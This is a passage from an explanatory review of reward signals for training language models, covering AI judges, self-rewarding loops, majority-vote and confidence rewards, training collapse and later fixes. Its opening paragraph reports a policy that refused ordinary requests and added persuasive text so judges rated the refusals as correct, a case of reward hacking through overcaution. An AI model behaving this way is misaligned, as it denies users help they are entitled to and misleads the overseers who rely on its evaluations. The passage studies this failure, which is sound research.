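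One highly rated policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that persuaded the judge the refusal was correct. It did this in all of the more than 100 responses the researchers inspected. Changing the gold judge's instructions to target the trick didn't stop it. The trick also worked on another benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1, where the policy beat a much stronger model at creative writing about 90% of the time. The judges' agreement with the gold judge on ordinary responses hadn't revealed this problem. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.86 for the small reasoning judge used to train this policy and 0.88 for the largest judge that answers immediately.

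### Is a judge better than a hurried annotator?

An AI judge may well agree with people about as well as they agree with each other. On summaries, Lee and colleagues' judge agreed with annotators 78% of the time, while annotators agree with one another 73% to 77% of the time, though the judge was tested only on pairs where annotators were confident, which made its test easier. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel matched expert graders about as well as such graders typically match each other. An expert can write a careful rubric once, and a judge can apply it to every response without getting tired. A judge can also compare two 400-word responses without the similar old responses or fresh human labels that statistical methods need.

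However, each of these agreement rates was measured on a particular set of responses. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria, but those responses came from a model that hadn't yet trained against it. Nobody can know a judge's error on the current policy's responses without checking some of them, and Liu and colleagues' experiment shows that another judge may not be a good enough check.

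The length example shows how misleading an earlier check can be. Suppose people rate 250-word responses highest, and their ratings fall with the square of the distance from that length. A judge that scores responses the same way but adds a constant bonus for each word will give its highest score to a longer response, say 350 words. Suppose response lengths have a standard deviation of 25 words, as before. The table shows how often the judge picks the response that people prefer.

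| Policy's average length | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 150 words | nearly 100% |
| 200 words | 99.8% |
| 250 words | 50% |
| 300 words | 0.5% |
| 350 words | 50% |
| 400 words | 99.8% |

This judge is far better than the linear reward model, which scores longer responses higher at any length. The judge passes a test on the old policy's responses, and it correctly scores the shorter of two responses of about 400 words higher. But a policy trained against it without a KL penalty will settle at 350 words, whether it starts from 150 or 400. With a judge that penalizes length too much, the policy would settle below 250 words. In either case, 100 human comparisons of the final policy's responses would reveal the problem, because people would agree with the judge on only about half of them.

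## What happens when the policy grades its own outputs?

A separate AI judge keeps its biases throughout training, and the policy can learn to exploit them. In self-rewarding, the policy grades its own responses instead. The judge then changes with every update, so it is always grading the kind of response it currently produces, and its grading may improve as its writing does. But its errors also change with the policy's outputs, and there is no second model to check its grades against.

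### One model that writes and judges

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model using its own grades of its responses. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 grading examples, keeping only grades that agreed with people's rankings. In each round, the policy wrote four responses to every new prompt and graded each one three times on a five-point scale, with a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The responses with the highest and lowest average grades formed a preference pair. Direct preference optimization on several thousand such pairs produced the next policy, which wrote and graded the next set of responses.

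| | Seed data only | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (AlpacaEval 2) | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with people's rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average response length (first policy = 1) | 1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

The judge's agreement with people rose by 3 points without any new human judgments. Yuan and colleagues suggest that grading is a form of instruction following, so a model that follows instructions better also grades better. The format of the rubric had a much larger effect. Before any training on grades, the model agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs using this rubric, but only 26.6% using a multiple-choice version.

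The test of the judge used human-written responses from a fixed dataset, while the policy's own responses grew to more than twice their original length. The test doesn't show how accurately the judge graded those longer responses. The win rates aren't corrected for length, and the rubric gives its fourth point to comprehensive answers, which may favor long ones. Yuan and colleagues list the growing length and possible reward hacking as open questions.

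### Later rounds

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) also trains the judging skill. The model grades its own judgments and trains on pairs of better and worse judgments as well as pairs of responses. The paper's baseline was the original self-rewarding loop with a control on length, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a win rate of 22.9%. The win rate rose to 26.9%, 30.4% and 34.9% over the first three rounds, but only to 35.5% in the fourth. Response length barely changed, so self-rewarding can improve a policy without making its answers longer, at least for a few rounds.

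*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) computes a response's reward from how much preference training has raised its probability, and compares this method with having the policy judge its own responses. Both methods did worse in the third round, where one self-judging policy's win rate fell from 21.8% to 16.9%. The paper suggests that reusing the same prompts in every round may have partly caused the decline.

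A model can rank the same two responses differently depending on how it computes the reward or which judging instructions it receives. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) trains the model to make these ways of judging agree. This removes contradictions, but the judgments all come from the same parameters and can agree on a mistake. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual reasoning steps, because earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly in mathematics.

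### Rewarding the most common answer

When a question has one right answer, the policy can grade its outputs without a rubric. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had the policy answer each question 64 times and treated the most common answer as correct. A response got a reward of 1 if it gave that answer and 0 otherwise. The paper calls this test-time reinforcement learning because the policy trained on the test questions themselves, without the answer key.

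A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the easier MATH-500. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

Some of these gains probably have little to do with mathematics. Before training, a smaller model solved only 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36% of the medium-difficulty ones, so something other than difficulty must have been holding it back. After training, it solved 71% of the easiest problems, and its answers to those problems were 73% shorter. It may have learned to finish its answers within the length limit.

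### Two questions, 60% and 40%

Suppose a policy answers one question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and each has only one tempting wrong answer. Among 65 responses, the majority answer is right about 95% of the time on the first question and 5% of the time on the second. Training on the majority answer therefore drives accuracy to 100% on the first and 0% on the second, leaving the average at 50%. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Co-RL* that, with two possible answers, accuracy goes to 100% if it starts above one half and to 0% if it starts below.

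The policy also loses variety. Before training, five responses to the second question would include the right answer 92% of the time, and a person or a test suite could have picked it out. After training, none would be right. Sampling more responses before each vote makes the majority on this question wrong more often, from 68% of the time with five responses to 95% with 65.

Average accuracy rises when wrong answers are scattered. If 20% of the samples give the right answer and eight wrong answers get 10% each, the right answer wins the vote and training can raise its share to 100%. If learning on one question didn't affect the others, final accuracy would equal that of the first majority vote. Zuo and colleagues exceeded that accuracy by more than 20 points on one set of problems, so learning on some questions must have helped with others.

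On AIME, the majority answer was right on only 37% of the problems at first, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues explain that when the majority answer is wrong, most wrong responses still differ from it, so they correctly get a reward of 0. But giving every response a reward of 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time, because the policy was right about 13% of the time. When the majority answer is wrong, training reinforces only wrong responses.

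### Rewarding confidence

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, do without voting. Their method, Intuitor, rewards a response $y$ of $T$ tokens for the policy's confidence while writing it:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

$U$ is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The reward is zero if the policy's next-token distribution is also uniform, and it grows as the policy concentrates probability on a few tokens. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 7,500 mathematics problems.

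| Reward | MATH-500 | Code generation | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.4% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| Correct answers | 63.6% | 8.5% | 6.9% |
| Most common answer | 63.6% | 8.6% | 6.2% |
| Confidence | 61.2% | 15.3% | 7.1% |

A simpler measure of confidence shows what such rewards do over many rounds. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses the log-probability that the policy gives its own response, and measures each round's changes from the current policy instead of the original one. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best next policy is

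$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\,e^{\log \pi_t(y\mid x)/\beta} = \pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

For $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. If there are only two possible responses, each with a different answer, one that starts at 60% rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds. Rewarding confidence therefore has much the same effect as rewarding the majority answer. The penalty doesn't prevent this concentration because its reference point moves with the policy.

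### How training collapses

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared rewards based on agreement among a model's answers with rewards based on its confidence in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* Accuracy rose and then fell with all of them. The timing of the fall depended more on how well the model's initial confidence matched its accuracy than on engineering choices. The exception was training on small datasets, which avoided collapse even when every initial majority answer was wrong. The number of steps before collapse also predicted how much a model would gain from training with correct answers.

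Collapse can go beyond losing the 40% question. A policy that gives the same answer to every question always agrees with itself, so it gets the highest possible majority reward. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw a policy converge on one final answer across whole batches of different questions as its accuracy collapsed. Over ten passes through the training data, training with majority voting reduced accuracy to near zero, and training with a confidence reward produced overconfident repetition. A stronger 14-billion-parameter model avoided the immediate collapse but still declined late in training.

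A model's answers can become less varied even while its accuracy improves. When Ye and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a set of competition problems, its accuracy rose from 22% to 41%, but the share of problems with at least one right answer among eight tries fell from 64% to 55%.

Developers would need to stop training before the collapse, but they can't use the reward to decide when, because agreement keeps rising. For each method that collapsed, Ye and colleagues chose the best checkpoint using validation problems with known answers. Their published scores for these methods therefore depend on some labels, even though the training used none.

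### Adding outside variation

Several methods from 2026 try to break the feedback loop in which a policy learns from its own votes. In Co-RL, two models train at the same time, and each gets a reward for matching the other's majority answer. Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, both models converge on the right answer if their starting accuracies on a question add up to more than 100%. For example, a model that starts at 40% would reach 100% with a partner that starts at 70%, and so would the partner. If the models start at 60% and 30%, both would fall to zero, although the first would have reached 100% by training alone.

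Paired models are most useful to each other when they make different mistakes. Before training, exactly one of the two models was right on 29% to 31% of the problems when they came from different families, compared with 19% to 25% when they were identical. The full version of Co-RL, called Co-RL+, pairs models from different families and gives one of them reworded questions. At the end of training, accuracy on MATH-500 was about 22 points higher with Co-RL than with majority voting, which had collapsed.

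Co-Rewarding takes majority votes from responses to reworded questions or from a slowly updated copy of the policy. Using the copy mainly delays the feedback, but it beat ordinary majority voting for two of four models in Yang and colleagues' tests.

OM-GRPO, from Ye and colleagues, still rewards popular answers but trains only on the reasoning before the final answer, not on the answer's own tokens. The policy then can't raise its reward just by making one answer more probable everywhere. Training was also stable when the answer tokens had a quarter of their usual weight, but it collapsed quickly at three quarters. The method also has the policy compare pairs of its solutions and adds the resulting answers to the vote. This worked slightly better than sampling eight times as many solutions and took about a quarter of the time. Leaving out the answer tokens can't correct a popular mistake,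 because the reasoning that leads to it still gets the higher reward.

To reduce the effect of luck in the vote, *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called GMAE. It samples 32 responses, forms many possible groups of 16, and averages the rewards each response would get across those groups. On the 40% question, a right response would be in the majority in about 21% of its groups, and a wrong one in about 79%. Averaging makes the updates less erratic but still favors the wrong answer.

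The table compares these methods with majority voting and with training on correct answers. Each study used its own benchmarks, so the rows can't be compared with each other.

| | Before training | Majority voting | New method | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-RL+, Qwen2.5 7B | 50.4% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 57.9% |
| Co-Rewarding (slow copy), Qwen2.5 7B | 50.4% | 54.9% | 55.8% | 57.9% |
| OM-GRPO, Qwen2.5 7B | 29.5% | 41.4% | 43.3% | 43.9% |
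| GMAE, Qwen3 8B | 27.7% | 34.5% | 37.1% | 40.9% |
| GMAE with slow copy, Qwen3 8B | 27.7% | 34.5% | 38.0% | 40.9% |

Other methods use the votes more cautiously. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only if the consensus is strong, and identifies answers to avoid. A 70% threshold would skip both example questions at first. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that voting discards information about the less common answers, and that the most common answer can reflect a systematic bias. As recently as November, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) noted that the field lacked a formal account of when such labels are reliable.

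### Letting in outcomes

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, train a reward model alongside the policy and use the results of real tasks, such as whether an agent completed a job on a computer. The reward model judges each step of an attempt $m$ times, giving $S_j = 1$ for a good step and $-1$ for a bad one. With $O = 1$ for a successful attempt and $-1$ for a failure, the policy's reward for a step is

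$$R = O + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S_j,$$

and judgment $j$ gets the reward $R\,S_j$. Suppose an attempt fails, and two of three judgments call a certain step good. Then $R = -1 + 1/3 = -2/3$, so the two favorable judgments get −2/3 and the unfavorable one gets +2/3. A majority vote would have rewarded the other side. The average judgment lies between −1 and 1, so it can weaken the effect of the outcome but never reverse it.

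| | Text game: policy's success | Text game: accuracy on steps | Computer tasks: policy's success | Computer tasks: accuracy on steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.0% | 47.0% | 40.4% | 86.0% |
| Fixed reward model | 51.1% | 47.0% | 48.3% | 86.0% |
| Reward model trained too | 55.6% | 52.4% | 49.6% | 88.7% |
| Task difficulty adjusted as well | 60.2% | 56.4% | 52.1% | 91.3% |

The policy learns from the outcomes even when the reward model stays fixed, so they account for much of its improvement. They are imperfect labels for single steps, because a failed attempt can contain good steps. But unlike a vote, they can contradict both models. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also brings in outside information, using tools to check answers so that a popular wrong answer can lose its reward.

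In *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026) get one response per prompt from a stronger model for tasks without a checkable outcome. The policy uses this response as an example when scoring its own responses, then subtracts the example's score from each of theirs. The subtraction can't change which response ranks highest, so the example helps only if seeing it makes the policy a better judge.

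### From mathematics to preferences

Most of these results come from questions with one correct answer. He, Zuo and colleagues note that many other tasks have no clear rule for which responses count as the same answer. Lang and colleagues' fruit salad question is a typical example.

Voting on which of two responses is better avoids this problem, but it removes the main reason voting works in mathematics. Wrong answers to a calculation can scatter over many values, so the right one can win with 20% of the votes. In a comparison, every mistaken vote goes to the same wrong answer. If the policy favors padded responses, most of its votes will go to the padded one.

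There is little evidence on open-ended text, but it includes Intuitor's AlpacaEval 2 scores. The confidence reward raised the score from 3.7% to 7.1%, but rewarding correct mathematical answers, which contain no information about people's preferences, raised it almost as much, to 6.9%. Both kinds of training may only have taught an unpolished model to give more orderly answers. Yuan and colleagues' experiments are closer to preference learning, but they covered only two rounds of self-rewarding.

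The methods also differ in what they hold fixed. When a separate reward model assigns pseudo-labels, the old human comparisons can stay in its training data, and it scores outputs the same way until developers retrain it. A self-judging policy has a fixed rubric, but how it applies that rubric can change with every update. With majority or confidence rewards, only the questions stay fixed.

In the length example, a reward model trained on its own labels moves the policy from 400 words to 525. If the policy's reward is instead the log-probability it assigns to each length, the average stays at 400. With $\beta = 1$, the standard deviation shrinks from 25 words to 18, 12.5 and 9 over three rounds. The policy doesn't move further from what people want, but it stops producing the shorter responses that training could have used to improve it.

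A policy that judges by a rubric could do better than either, if its pretraining taught it that people dislike padding. It could also come to prefer the style it has learned to write. Developers can check whether its standards have changed by saving an early copy and having both versions grade the same responses. If the grades differ, only human judgments could show which version is right.
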